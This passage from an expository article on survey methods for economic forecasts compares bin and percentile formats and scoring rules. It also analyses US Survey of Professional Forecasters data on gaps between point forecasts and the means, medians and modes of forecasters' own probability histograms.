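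Their percentile method doesn't require respondents to state numerical probabilities. Suppose a respondent says that inflation will almost certainly be between 0% and 20%. The first question is whether it is more likely to be below or above 10%. If the respondent answers "above", the next question uses 15%, halfway between 10% and 20%. If the answer is then "below", the next question uses 12.5%. The questions continue until two successive dividing points are less than 1.5 percentage points apart, and the last dividing point is used as the median. Repeating the procedure on each side of the median gives the 25th and 75th percentiles.

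Every respondent first gave a point forecast, and the average was 5.51%. The researchers then assigned the formats at random, so this average can serve as a benchmark for all of them:

| Format | Average mean | Average gap | Probability of deflation | Correlation of point forecast and mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins centred on zero | 5.09% | +0.42 | 13.3% | 0.51 |
| Bins centred on own forecast | 6.27% | −0.76 | 7.1% | 0.85 |
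| Percentiles by repeated halving | 6.21% | −0.70 | 1.4% to 2.8% | 0.73 |

The sign of the average gap depends on the format. An analyst using the zero-centred bins would conclude that the British public saw downside risks to inflation, while an analyst using either of the other formats would conclude the opposite. The same reversal occurred in a larger American survey in November 2024. Among respondents who had received no information about professional forecasts, the stated distributions had an average mean of 3.24% with zero-centred bins and 5.06% with percentiles, while the average point forecast was just over 4%.

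Different people answered in each format, so the groups themselves might have differed. Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, rule this out for a related comparison by asking the same American households twice, once with bins and once with scenarios. The same person's two inflation distributions differed, and the discrepancy was smaller but still noticeable for unemployment.

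Centred bins give the highest correlation, 0.85, and *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales* (2025) reports that centring on each household's point forecast improved response quality more than any other shift of the scale. But centring itself produces some of that correlation. If people's answers drift towards the middle of the scale, and the middle is their own point forecast, the gap between the mean and the point forecast will shrink. This helps a central bank that wants a sensible average but makes the gap harder for researchers to measure.

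Percentiles avoid this problem, but they have weaknesses in the tails. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues tested their method on known distributions by letting participants draw 20 of 100 numbers and then describe the full set. With bins, the typical participant overstated the chance of a negative number by 11 percentage points. With repeated halving, the typical participant understated it, by 3 points when the distribution was symmetric (true chance 21%) and by almost 10 when it was skewed (true chance 26%). Halving came closer to the true mean in both cases, but by understating the chance of low outcomes it can hide the tail a researcher is looking for. It also stops at the 25th and 75th percentiles, and an early mistake about the median carries over to both.

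In a shorter format, which Pavlova (2024) tested, experts give only the most likely value, the minimum and the maximum. This is easy to answer, but the analyst must assume the shape of the distribution. If it is triangular, the mean is the average of the three numbers, so answers of 2.5%, −2% and 4% imply a mean of 1.5%, one percentage point below the most likely value. The result is the same whether the expert thinks growth close to −2% is a remote possibility or a serious risk.

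For a small panel of experts, percentiles seem better, provided the survey asks for percentiles beyond the quartiles and includes at least one direct question about the probability of a bad outcome. Fixed bins still make sense for a long-running series, or where the plausible range is well known and stable. The closed bins should extend far enough that hardly anyone needs the open-ended ones.

### Paying for accuracy

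Professional forecasters have more reason to get their point forecasts right than their probabilities. About two-thirds of respondents to the ECB's special survey routinely evaluated the accuracy of their point forecasts, but only two institutions did so for their distributions.

A survey can reward accurate probabilities with a proper scoring rule, under which people maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. The most common one for histograms is the quadratic rule. If the outcome falls in bin k, the score is

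S = 2xₖ − Σ xᵢ² + 1

where xᵢ is the reported probability of bin i. For a forecaster who believes the probabilities are pᵢ, the expected score works out as

E(S) = 1 + Σ pᵢ² − Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when every xᵢ equals pᵢ.

Because the last term is a sum of squares, small misreports reduce the expected score very little. An expert who believes there is a 5% chance of recession and a 95% chance of growth, but reports 0% and 100%, loses an expected 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 points on a scale from 0 to 2. If the score determines the chance of winning a €10 prize, the expected loss is two and a half cents. The quadratic rule therefore gives people hardly any reason to think about the small tail probabilities that skew depends on.

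Rewards can also make point predictions reveal percentiles. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, deduct a points for every unit by which a prediction is too low and b points for every unit by which it is too high. As with absolute error, the best prediction is where raising it slightly would save as much as it costs. With F as the probability of an outcome below the prediction, this means

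a(1 − F) = bF, so F = a / (a + b)

If overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, the best prediction is the median. If overestimates are penalized three times as heavily, it is the 25th percentile, and at nine times it is the 10th. Several predictions under different penalties trace out the distribution without requiring the respondent to state a probability.

Eyting and Schmidt tried this on 282 people in a Frankfurt laboratory. Participants predicted quantities such as the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and a past temperature. Half of the treatments used four bins with the quadratic rule, and half used three point predictions with unequal penalties. Both methods paid participants in chances of winning a prize rather than directly in money, so that dislike of risk would not distort the answers.

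The bins produced distributions that were too narrow in 8 of 15 comparisons, while the distributions from point predictions were too narrow in none. But the point predictions were biased for the dots and the temperatures and the bin responses were not, probably because the bins gave uninformed participants a hint about the plausible range. That helps only when the designer already knows the range, and in a real forecast the designer often doesn't. The experiment changed the format and the payment rule together, so their effects can't be separated.

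Paying people for accuracy doesn't remove every distortion in the beliefs they report. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2019), in *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*, told participants that a computer would pick its auction bid at random from a range, with every bid equally likely, and paid them for accurate beliefs about that bid. Most still reported a distribution with a peak inside the range. A histogram's peak, and therefore its mode, may partly reflect how people fill in histograms.

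Payment works only if the outcome becomes known while the money still matters to the respondent, and if the money outweighs any other interest in the answer, such as an employer's. For a professional panel, a few euros will rarely be enough. It may be more useful to send members regular scores for both their distributions and their point forecasts, and to explain the scoring method in advance.

### Whether to show respondents their inconsistencies

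An online form can do little harm by pointing out that probabilities don't add up to 100%, or that someone's P10 is higher than their median. Warning about a gap between the point forecast and the mean is riskier, because the gap may not be a mistake. An expert who is told that a forecast of 2.5% doesn't match a mean of 1.9% may change the forecast to 1.9%, even if both answers were correct. The data will then show no gap, and nobody will know whether the original gap came from skewed beliefs or carelessness.

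Researchers can learn from respondents' reactions without prompting them to make their answers consistent. In their American survey of 4,018 people, Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues calculated the median and the probability of deflation from each person's answers. They then asked whether these figures seemed about right, without saying where they came from. Among people who had used zero-centred bins, 46% agreed with their own probability of deflation, and 42% thought it should be lower. Among those who had used repeated halving, 56% agreed, and those who disagreed were more likely to want a higher figure.

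These reactions help separate beliefs from the effects of the format. If most people reject a tail they reported a few minutes earlier, the resulting gap is weak evidence about their beliefs. But even the better format had a rejection rate of 44%, which suggests that many respondents don't hold very definite probabilities.

Researchers should therefore save the first answers before showing respondents anything, store any revisions separately and ask neutral questions. If they show the follow-up to only a randomly chosen half of the panel, they can also see whether it changes how people answer in the next round.

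### A model questionnaire

The following version is for a new survey of experts in December 2026. It uses the median as the point forecast and percentiles for the distribution.

*All questions concern the growth of real GDP in the United States in 2027. Growth means the percentage change from the average level in 2026 to the average level in 2027. Please allow for everything that could happen, including a recession or an unexpected boom, and do not assume that your baseline scenario will come true.*

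1. Which growth rate is equally likely to turn out too high or too low?
2. Please complete these statements.
   - There is a 1 in 10 chance that growth will be below __%.
   - There is a 1 in 4 chance that growth will be below __%.
   - There is a 1 in 4 chance that growth will be above __%.
   - There is a 1 in 10 chance that growth will be above __%.
3. If growth does turn out below your first figure in question 2, what do you expect it to be on average? What if it turns out above your last figure?
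4. What is the percentage chance that real GDP will be lower in 2027 than in 2026?
5. If you have already given clients or the public a forecast for 2027, what was it? Was it the most likely value, the middle value, the average, the outcome without major shocks, or something else?

*The form now saves the answers. It shows question 6 only if the answers to questions 2 and 4 clearly disagree.*

6. Your answers suggest two different chances that GDP will fall, __% and __%. Which is closer to your view, or would you give another figure?

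Question 3 deals with the open ends. It asks for averages, which people find difficult, so the answers will be rough, but they are probably better than an analyst's guess about where the tails stop. With L and H as the two answers, and with probability spread evenly between neighbouring percentiles, the mean is

0.10 L + 0.15 (P10 + P25)/2 + 0.25 (P25 + P50)/2 + 0.25 (P50 + P75)/2 + 0.15 (P75 + P90)/2 + 0.10 H

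The expert with the six-bin distribution would answer −1.0% for L, 3.7% for H, and 0%, 1.25%, 2.2%, 2.8% and 3.3% for the percentiles. The formula gives a mean of 1.9%, the same as the histogram's mean, and a gap of 0.3 points. If this expert had published a forecast of 2.5%, the answer to question 5 would show whether it was the mode or a baseline without shocks.

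## Measuring the gap between the point forecast and the mean

Most surveys that collect both kinds of answer use histograms, and a histogram doesn't determine the mean exactly. It can show a 45% chance of growth between 2% and 3%, but not whether that probability is concentrated near 2.1% or 2.9%. The earlier examples placed each bin's probability at its midpoint. With bins one percentage point wide, the resulting mean can be off by up to half a point, nearly as much as the 0.6-point gap in those examples.

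### Bounds on the mean

Engelberg and colleagues avoided the guess by calculating the lowest and highest means that a histogram allows. Suppose Forecaster A (also invented) expects growth of 2.5% and gives these probabilities:

| Growth | Probability | Running total | Probability × lower edge | Probability × upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1% to 0% | 5% | 5% | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0% to 1% | 15% | 20% | 0.00 | 0.15 |
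| 1% to 2% | 25% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2% to 3% | 45% | 90% | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| 3% to 4% | 10% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 100% | | 1.4 | 2.4 |

A's mean would be 1.4% if all the probability in each bin were at the lower edge, and 2.4% if it were all at the upper edge. The mean must lie within these bounds, and the midpoint mean of 1.9% is halfway between them. A's point forecast of 2.5% is above the upper bound, so it can't be the mean. It exceeds the mean by at least 0.1 percentage points and at most 1.1.

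The median must be in the bin from 2% to 3%, because the running total passes 50% there. If the probability is spread evenly within the bin, the median is about 2.1%. The mode is harder to locate, since a narrow spike could be in any bin. Engelberg and colleagues assume it is in the bin with the most probability, which for A is also 2% to 3%. A's forecast of 2.5% is in that bin, so by this test it could be either the median or the mode.

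The mode is much more likely than the median. For the median to be 2.5%, only 5% of the probability could lie between 2% and 2.5%, leaving 40% between 2.5% and 3%. The density would then have to fall just above 2% and rise again above 2.5%. If A's distribution has only one peak, the density just above 2% must be at least the average density in the bin below, which is 25% per percentage point. The 5% needed to reach the median then spans at most 0.2 points, so the median can't be higher than 2.2%.

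Checking whether a forecast falls inside the bounds is a fairly lenient test. When all the bins have the same width, the bounds are half a bin width either side of the midpoint mean, so with one-point bins a forecast fails only if it is more than 0.5 points from that mean. A gap of 0.4 points would pass, but it would fail with half-point bins, where the limit is 0.25. Engelberg and colleagues therefore treat the share of forecasts inside the bounds as the largest possible share of people who report their mean, not as an estimate of it.

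With unequal bins, the distance between the bounds is Σ pₖwₖ, where wₖ is the width of bin k. If A's lowest bin ran from −3% to 0%, much like the wide recession bin in today's US SPF, the distance would be 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 points. The lower bound would drop to 1.3% and the upper bound would stay at 2.4%.

The tests for the median and the mode are sensitive to rounding because their bounds are the edges of the questionnaire's bins. A forecaster whose median is 2.95% and who rounds it to 3% lands in the next bin and fails the test. The bounds on the mean always leave half a bin on each side of the midpoint mean, so rounding causes fewer failures. Small differences between the results for the mean, the median and the mode are therefore not very informative.

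### Open bins

Suppose A's questionnaire had a bottom bin of "below 0%" instead of "−1% to 0%". The 5% probability in that bin could then lie anywhere below zero, so the lower bound on the mean would be minus infinity. The upper bound would not change, because it already places that 5% at 0%. A's point forecast would still be above the highest possible mean. An analyst can therefore look for point forecasts above the mean without closing the bottom bin, and needs to close it only to measure the gap.

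The number can depend heavily on where the bin ends. The table below uses midpoints to compare two versions of A's questionnaire. In one, the bottom bin is "below 0%" and holds 5% of the probability. In the other, it is "below 1%" and holds 20%, because it combines A's two lowest bins.

| Where the bottom bin ends | Mean (gap) with 5% below 0% | Mean (gap) with 20% below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One bin width down | 1.90% (0.60) | 1.95% (0.55) |
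| Two bin widths down | 1.88% (0.63) | 1.85% (0.65) |
| At −5% | 1.80% (0.70) | 1.45% (1.05) |
| At −13% | 1.60% (0.90) | 0.65% (1.85) |

Moving the end of the bin by d points moves the mean by d/2 times the probability in the bin. With 5% in the bin, the choice between one and two bin widths hardly matters. With 20%, the gap calculated from the same answers is more than three times as large if the researcher allows for a depression instead of stopping at one bin width.

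Engelberg and colleagues set the −13% limit in the table from the worst year of growth since 1930. *Probability Distributions or Point Predictions?* (Clements, 2012) instead gives each open-ended bin the width of a regular bin, so "below −2%" becomes −3% to −2%. Both rules are defensible, and a careful analyst would report the gap under each.

Open bins are a common problem. Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022) report in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys* that the share of US SPF forecasters who used at least one open bin reached 70% for growth and 90% for inflation in some surveys before 1992. Since then it has averaged about 20%, with peaks of 40% or more. The problem is worst in crises, when skew matters most. Clements and colleagues describe how, in the first quarter of 2009, members of the ECB's panel were so pessimistic about growth over the coming year that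 they concentrated their probabilities in the open bottom bin. Their means for that quarter depend largely on where the researcher assumes the bin ends.

### Fitting a curve to the histogram

Researchers often want a single figure for the mean, and they get it by assuming how the probability is distributed within the bins. The common methods give the following results for Forecaster A. The figures for the two curves are approximate.

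| Method | Mean | Median | Mode | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds only | 1.4% to 2.4% | 2% to 3% | 2% to 3% | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| Midpoints or even spread | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2% to 3% | 0.6 |
| Generalised beta | 1.95% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.55 |
| Normal | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5 |

**Midpoints.** Placing each bin's probability at its midpoint gives the same mean as spreading it evenly across the bin. That mean is probably a little off when neighbouring bins hold very different probabilities. For example, A gives 25% to growth of 1% to 2% and 45% to growth of 2% to 3%, so the 25% is more likely to lie towards the upper end of its bin. The main advantage of using midpoints is that anyone can check the calculation by hand.

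**Triangles.** A forecaster who uses only one or two bins provides too little information for a flexible curve. Engelberg and colleagues fit a triangle with two equal sides in these cases. With one bin, the triangle covers the bin exactly. With two bins of width 1, it covers all of the fuller bin and extends t points into the other one. The corner of length t holds 2t²/(1 + t)² of the triangle's area. Setting this equal to α, the probability in the less full bin, gives

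t = √(α/2) / (1 − √(α/2))

For a forecaster who gives 20% to growth of 1% to 2% and 80% to growth of 2% to 3%, t is 0.46, so the triangle runs from 1.54% to 3%. Its mean is 2.27%, compared with 2.30% using the bin midpoints. The difference is trivial, but the triangle is symmetric, so this method can't detect skew. It covered 939 of the 3,173 forecasts in the original study.

**The generalised beta.** For three or more bins, Engelberg and colleagues fit a beta curve, which has two parameters for its shape (a and b) and two for its ends (l and r). The ends are the outer edges of the bins the forecaster used, unless one of those bins is open, in which case the fitting procedure also chooses the end. The procedure picks the values of a and b that minimise

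Σ [B(tᵢ) − F(tᵢ)]²

where F(tᵢ) is the forecaster's running total at the upper edge of bin i and B(tᵢ) is the curve's. Both a and b must be greater than 1, which gives the curve a single peak. Its mean is l + (r − l) × a/(a + b).

The beta curve can be skewed, so researchers interested in risks tend to prefer it. But it is also smooth, and it flattens A's histogram. It gives growth of 2% to 3% a probability of about 36%, compared with the 45% that A stated, and moves the mode down to 2.2%. An analyst who trusted the curve might conclude that 2.5% is too high to be A's mode, although it is the midpoint of the bin to which A gave the highest probability.

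**The normal distribution** needs only a mean and a standard deviation, with no endpoints to choose. It gives some probability to every outcome, including those to which the forecaster gave 0%. In *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, Clements (2025) uses it when he needs a single figure for the mean, partly because it requires fewer choices than the beta.

Fitting a normal distribution is a reasonable way to estimate a mean but a poor way to study skew, because it forces skew to zero. The fitted curve puts A's mean, median and mode all at about 2.0%, half a point below A's forecast. It then looks as if A raised the forecast deliberately, even though the raw histogram has an obvious long lower tail that could explain the gap.

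A skewed version of the bell curve avoids this. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, fitted one to the US SPF panel's average histograms from 1981 to early 2020. The growth curves were mostly skewed toward low values, and the inflation curves were usually skewed toward high values. Allowing for skew brought little improvement on average, although the skewed curve fit better around the Great Recession.

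These results suggest the direction of skew in the panel as a whole, but an average histogram can be skewed even when every individual's is symmetric. If eight forecasters hold symmetric beliefs centred on 2.5% and two hold symmetric beliefs centred on 0%, their average has a long lower tail. Because that tail comes from disagreement between forecasters rather than any one forecaster's fear of a recession, the gap needs to be calculated separately for each person.

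**Bayesian fitting.** Fitting any of these curves treats the forecaster's reported probabilities as exact and produces a single answer, with no indication of how uncertain it is. Bassetti and colleagues instead treat the reported probabilities as a noisy version of the real ones. They assume that each forecaster's beliefs follow a mixture of two normal curves, which can be skewed or have two peaks, and that a forecaster may write 0% for an outcome they consider unlikely but possible. They sort forecasters into types and estimate them all together, so the estimated shape for someone who used few bins draws partly on the answers of similar forecasters. The result is a range of plausible means for each person, from which an analyst could calculate the probability that the gap is positive.

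One respondent in their data shows why this flexibility helps. In the second quarter of 2019, this person gave positive probability to 2020 growth of −2% to −1% and of 1% to 3%, but none to growth between −1% and 1%. The forecaster may have expected either a recession or normal growth, or may have left the gap through carelessness. A beta curve with one peak has to assign some probability to that gap.

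Bassetti and colleagues concede that the method's assumptions about noise don't fit well with most people's use of round numbers, and they rely on the model's flexibility to limit the resulting error. Borrowing information from other forecasters is also awkward if the aim is to find out whether one unusual forecaster has an unusual tail.

To measure the gap, it seems best to start with the bounds, report the midpoint gap next to them, and use fitted curves only as a check. If the sign of the gap changes from one method to another, the histogram doesn't contain enough information to determine the sign. For judging whether a forecaster reported the mode, the fullest bin of the raw histogram is a better guide than the peak of any fitted curve.

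### The original study, 1992 to 2004

Engelberg, Manski and Williams released their study as a working paper in 2006 and published it as a journal article in 2009. The figures below are from the working paper. They begin the working paper's summary with the finding that forecasters describe their beliefs in different ways, and the article's summary with the finding that most point forecasts are close to the centre of the distribution. In both, they report that the exceptions tend to be favourable, meaning higher growth or lower inflation than the distribution implies.

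The sample has 3,173 pairs of point forecasts and histograms from 116 forecasters, with 1,623 pairs for growth and 1,550 for inflation. All are for the current calendar year. The questionnaire printed the previous year's level of GDP and prices, so the researchers could convert each forecast level into a growth rate without guessing the base. In 363 cases an open bin made the bounds on the mean infinitely wide, but the bounds on the median and the mode were always finite.

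In the table, the shares above and below are percentages of all forecasts in the four quarterly surveys combined, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Compared with | Inside, first-quarter surveys | Inside, fourth-quarter surveys | Above, all surveys | Below, all surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: mean | 83.0% | 93.7% | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Growth: median | 75.3% | 89.9% | 12.8% | 4.5% |
| Growth: mode | 85.2% | 92.0% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
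| Inflation: mean | 82.4% | 88.9% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| Inflation: median | 79.3% | 87.6% | 3.7% | 12.7% |
| Inflation: mode | 84.4% | 89.9% | 1.6% | 11.5% |

Most forecasts pass every test, and more pass as the year goes on. In the fourth-quarter surveys, 59% of forecasters put all their probability for growth in one or two bins, compared with 7% in the first quarter. When a distribution is this narrow, its mean, median and mode are close together, so a mismatch with the point forecast is unlikely.

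Growth forecasts outside the bounds on the mean are nearly three times as likely to be above them as below, while inflation forecasts outside the bounds are about 14 times as likely to be below as above. Forecasts within the bounds show the same tendency when compared with the fitted curves. About 59% of the growth forecasts were above the fitted median, and 71% of the inflation forecasts were at or below it.

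### The longer record, 1981 to 2019

The 2025 study by Clements applies the same bounds to the US SPF from the third quarter of 1981 to the end of 2019, before the pandemic. It covers about 8,600 pairs for growth and 8,400 for inflation. Unlike the original study, it includes forecasts for the following year, so the longest-horizon forecasts are those made in the first quarter for the next calendar year. Each cell in the table gives the share of point forecasts above the bounds, then the share below them.

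| Survey and target year | Mean: above / below | Median: above / below | Mode: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, first quarter, next year | 18.4% / 4.7% | 14.2% / 5.2% | 6.7% / 6.2% |
| Growth, first quarter, same year | 11.6% / 6.5% | 9.3% / 8.5% | 6.1% / 9.1% |
| Growth, fourth quarter, same year | 4.1% / 3.4% | 4.2% / 4.3% | 3.9% / 4.3% |
| Inflation, first quarter, next year | 5.2% / 16.0% | 6.7% / 14.5% | 6.4% / 13.2% |
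| Inflation, first quarter, same year | 3.0% / 20.3% | 3.7% / 19.1% | 3.7% / 16.9% |
| Inflation, fourth quarter, same year | 2.4% / 10.7% | 2.7% / 11.0% | 3.0% / 10.7% |

At the longest horizon, almost a quarter of growth forecasts can't be the mean of the forecaster's own distribution, and four out of five of those are too high. For inflation the share is about a fifth, and three out of four of those are too low.

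The percentages combine surveys with different bin widths, and narrower bins make the test stricter. Until the end of 1991 the bins were two points wide, and a forecast failed only if it was more than one point from the midpoint mean. The limit fell to half a point in 1992 and, for inflation, to a quarter of a point in 2014. Some of the rise in failures after a change of bins therefore comes from the stricter test. To compare periods, an analyst can merge neighbouring narrow bins before calculating the bounds, or count the midpoint gaps that exceed the same size in every period. Neither remedy is perfect, because people also answer differently when the bins are narrower.

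The split by period also shows that the usual tendency to give low point forecasts for inflation isn't a fixed feature of the survey. At the longest horizon between 2014 and 2019, 15.8% of inflation forecasts were above the bounds on the mean and 13.2% were below. In the previous two decades, the figures were 2.3% and 16.3%. Stricter bounds would tend to increase both shares, so they can't explain why the share above rose about sevenfold while the share below fell.

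### Comparing the same forecasts with the mode

Comparing the forecasts with the mode helps show whether skew could explain these gaps. If forecasters had symmetric beliefs and raised their growth forecasts, the forecasts would tend to exceed the mean, median and mode. If they instead reported the mode of negatively skewed beliefs, their forecasts would not tend to exceed the mode.

The growth forecasts look like reported modes. At the longest horizon, about 176 of the 955 forecasts are above the bounds on the mean and 45 are below. Compared with the mode, about 64 are above and 59 below, so the imbalance nearly disappears. At the shorter horizons, slightly more forecasts are below the fullest bin than above it. The median gives results in between, as expected if the distributions are skewed toward low growth.

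For inflation, unlike growth, most of the imbalance remains when point forecasts are compared with the mode instead of the mean. About twice as many forecasts are below the fullest bin as above it at the longest horizon (13.2% against 6.4%), and more than four times as many in first-quarter surveys about the same year. Some forecasters give inflation figures that are lower than any reasonable centre of their own distribution, so reporting the mode of an upwardly skewed distribution can't fully explain why their point forecasts are below the mean. The inflation result is also a useful check on the growth result, because it shows that the mode test can detect an imbalance when there is one.

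In the 2006 working paper, more growth forecasts were above the median (12.8%) than above the mean (9.6%). Downward skew in growth beliefs should produce the opposite. Forecasts that narrowly cross the edge of a bin might explain this, but it's hard to see why they would mostly cross in one direction. The two studies also cover different periods, and the longer record shows the expected order.

*Explanations of the inconsistencies in survey respondents' forecasts* (Clements, 2008) used a stricter standard, counting a forecast as inconsistent only if it was outside the bounds on the mean, the median and the mode at once. Favourable inflation forecasts still outnumbered unfavourable ones by about two to one, and growth forecasts still tended to be optimistic.

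For growth, this mild lean towards optimism could appear even if forecasts were evenly balanced around the mode. A forecast can be too high on every test only if it is above the mode's bin, and too low on every test only if it is below the bounds on the mean. In the later data for the longest horizon, at most 6.7% of forecasts can be too high on every test, and at most 4.7% can be too low.

The point forecast may match the mode only because of how people fill in histograms. A forecaster may start with their point forecast, give its bin the highest probability and then spread the rest around it. The point forecast would then be in the fullest bin whatever the forecaster believed about the risks. The lower tail might reflect a real worry about recession, or it might just be the probability left over after the forecaster filled in that bin. The second possibility deserves some weight, because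 Clements found that histograms inconsistent with the point forecast are less accurate than consistent ones, and that inconsistencies are more common after large revisions.

Forecasters would also produce the pattern in the growth data if they reported a baseline that assumes no major shocks. A's 2.5% could be such a baseline just as easily as a mode.

Similar totals can also hide opposite habits that cancel out. The 64 growth forecasts above the mode and the 59 below it might be occasional departures by people who normally report the mode, or they might come from optimists who shade their forecasts up and pessimists who shade theirs down. The second explanation is plausible because individual forecasters tend to repeat their reporting habits. This repetition also makes the 955 pairs weaker evidence than 955 pairs from different people would be.

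The results for next year are less certain because the growth forecast for that year is the ratio of two forecast levels. Engelberg and colleagues left these forecasts out for that reason. If a forecaster's levels for this year and next year are both 0.4% above their means, the implied growth rate shows no gap. The true gap at the longest horizon could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

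An analyst who has the individual answers can do better than compare totals. For each point forecast above the bounds on the mean, the analyst can check whether the forecast is in the fullest bin and whether the histogram has lower skew. Forecaster A's point forecast of 2.5% is in the fullest bin, and the histogram has lower skew on both measures, with a third-moment coefficient of −0.58 and a percentile measure of −0.33.

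## Telling skewed beliefs from unequal costs of error and favourable reporting

Forecaster A's point forecast of 2.5% could be the mode of a distribution with lower skew. It is also at about the 68th percentile of A's histogram, which is roughly what A should report if forecasting too low is twice as bad as forecasting too high. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single point forecast and histogram.

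A pair of answers is more informative when the histogram has no skew. Suppose Forecaster B (also invented) expects growth of 3.2% and gives these probabilities:

| Growth | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% to 2% | 20% | 30% |
| 2% to 3% | 40% | 70% |
| 3% to 4% | 20% | 90% |
| 4% to 5% | 10% | 100% |

B's mean and median are both 2.5%, which is also the middle of the fullest bin, so B's point forecast is 0.7 points above all three. Skew can't explain this gap, because the mean and median can't be above 3% however the probability is spread within the bins, and the fullest bin also ends at 3%. A baseline forecast that ignores bad outcomes doesn't fit well either. If B left out everything below 2%, which is 30% of the probability, the mean calculated from bin midpoints would rise only to about 3.1%.

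### How unequal costs raise a forecast

B may work for a company that loses more from underpredicting demand than from overpredicting it. Suppose each percentage point of underprediction costs a, and each point of overprediction costs b. The forecast that minimises B's expected cost then has a probability of a/(a + b) below it, as with the unequal penalties in Eyting and Schmidt's experiment. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, 3.2% is B's 74th percentile, because 70% lies below 3% and the first fifth of the next bin adds 4%. For unequal costs to explain B's forecast, a/b would have to be 0.74/0.26, so underprediction would have to cost about 2.8 times as much as overprediction.

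With those costs, B gains a fair amount by reporting 3.2% instead of 2.5%. At 2.5%, the expected shortfall and the expected overshoot are both 0.45 points, so the expected cost is 2.85 × 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.73. At 3.2%, the expected shortfall rises to 0.89 but the expected overshoot drops to 0.19, and the expected cost falls to 1.45.

The ratio of 2.8 is imprecise because the histogram shows only that 3.2% is between the 70th and 90th percentiles, which allows any ratio from 2.3 to 9. More importantly, any forecast within a distribution is one of its percentiles, so some cost ratio can justify it. The unequal-cost explanation is testable only when the same ratio has to fit several of B's forecasts.

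Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, work out what should happen as uncertainty changes. If beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best forecast under these costs is

x = μ + σ × Φ⁻¹(a/(a + b))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For the 74th percentile this number is 0.64. B's standard deviation is 1.10, so the formula gives a gap of 0.70, the same as the histogram.

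They also treat a loss function called linex, under which the cost of an error rises roughly in proportion to its size on one side and exponentially on the other. For an outcome Y and a forecast x, the cost is

L = exp(c(Y − x)) − c(Y − x) − 1

A positive c makes underprediction the more expensive error. Setting the slope of the expected cost to zero gives exp(cx) = E[exp(cY)]. For a normal distribution, the right-hand side equals exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), so

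x = μ + cσ²/2

Under linex loss, the shift is proportional to the variance instead of the standard deviation. If B's beliefs are roughly normal, a gap of 0.7 requires c to be about 1.17. The loss from underpredicting is then 2.2 times the loss from overpredicting for errors of one point, and 4.9 times for errors of two points. If B's standard deviation doubled, the gap would double to 1.4 points under linear loss and quadruple to 2.8 under linex.

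This account assumes that unequal costs affect the point forecast but not the histogram, which is reasonable if forecasters are rewarded for reporting honest probabilities. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, construct a score that penalizes misplaced probability more heavily on one side and prove that honest reporting still earns the highest expected score. But the US SPF doesn't pay its panel by any such score. If B also shades the histogram upwards, the gap between it and the point forecast will understate the shading.

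### Tests that separate the explanations

A gap between the point forecast and the mean that grows with the spread of the distribution is, on its own, weak evidence of unequal costs of error. Someone who reports the mode of a distribution with lower skew will show the same pattern, because the distance between the mode and the mean doubles when the distribution becomes twice as wide without changing shape.

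The explanations are easier to tell apart when the histogram's shape changes. The table shows the gap that each of three reporting habits would produce with four histograms. The two skewed histograms are the six-bin example from earlier and its mirror image.

| Histogram | Reports the middle of the fullest bin | Reports the 74th percentile | Always adds 0.7 points to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's histogram | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
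| Narrower and symmetric (20%, 60%, 20%) | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Lower skew | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Upper skew | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

The bottom row is the most useful because, when the longer tail moves to the high side, the gap changes sign for a forecaster who reports the mode but stays positive for one who fears underprediction. Symmetric histograms also help, because a forecaster who reports the mode then has no gap, however wide the histogram is. With enough rounds, an analyst could regress the gap on the histogram's standard deviation and the distance from its mean to the middle of its fullest bin. If the forecaster reports the mode, the coefficient should be near 1 on the distance and near 0 on the standard deviation.

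The next check is whether the gap recurs for the same forecaster. Recurrence is mainly evidence against random error. A forecaster's employer and incentives change slowly, so a gap caused by them should recur, but worries about recession and the habit of reporting the mode can also last for years.

Recessions and bursts of inflation are usually the long tails, so a forecaster who reports the mode will tend to give growth forecasts above the mean and inflation forecasts below it. Favourable forecasts therefore don't prove that forecasters are trying to please anyone. Histograms whose longer tail is on the favourable side are more informative. If a forecaster sees a small chance of a boom and still gives a growth forecast above the mean, skew is probably not the reason, although a short, heavy lower side can also produce such a forecast.

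### What the US SPF shows about spread and persistence

Engelberg and colleagues found that the distance between each point forecast and the fitted median correlated with the interquartile range (the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile), at 0.25 for growth and 0.29 for inflation. They consider this reasonable if forecasters report favourable percentiles, since any fixed percentile other than the median moves away from the median as the distribution widens.

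These correlations are weak, since the spread accounts for 6% and 8% of the variation in distance. They are also based on distance regardless of direction, so they could come from forecasters who are careless in both directions and miss by more when they are less certain. Few forecasters look like B. Of the 1,623 growth forecasts, 51 were at the 50th percentile of the fitted distribution, 14 at the 75th and 9 at the 25th.

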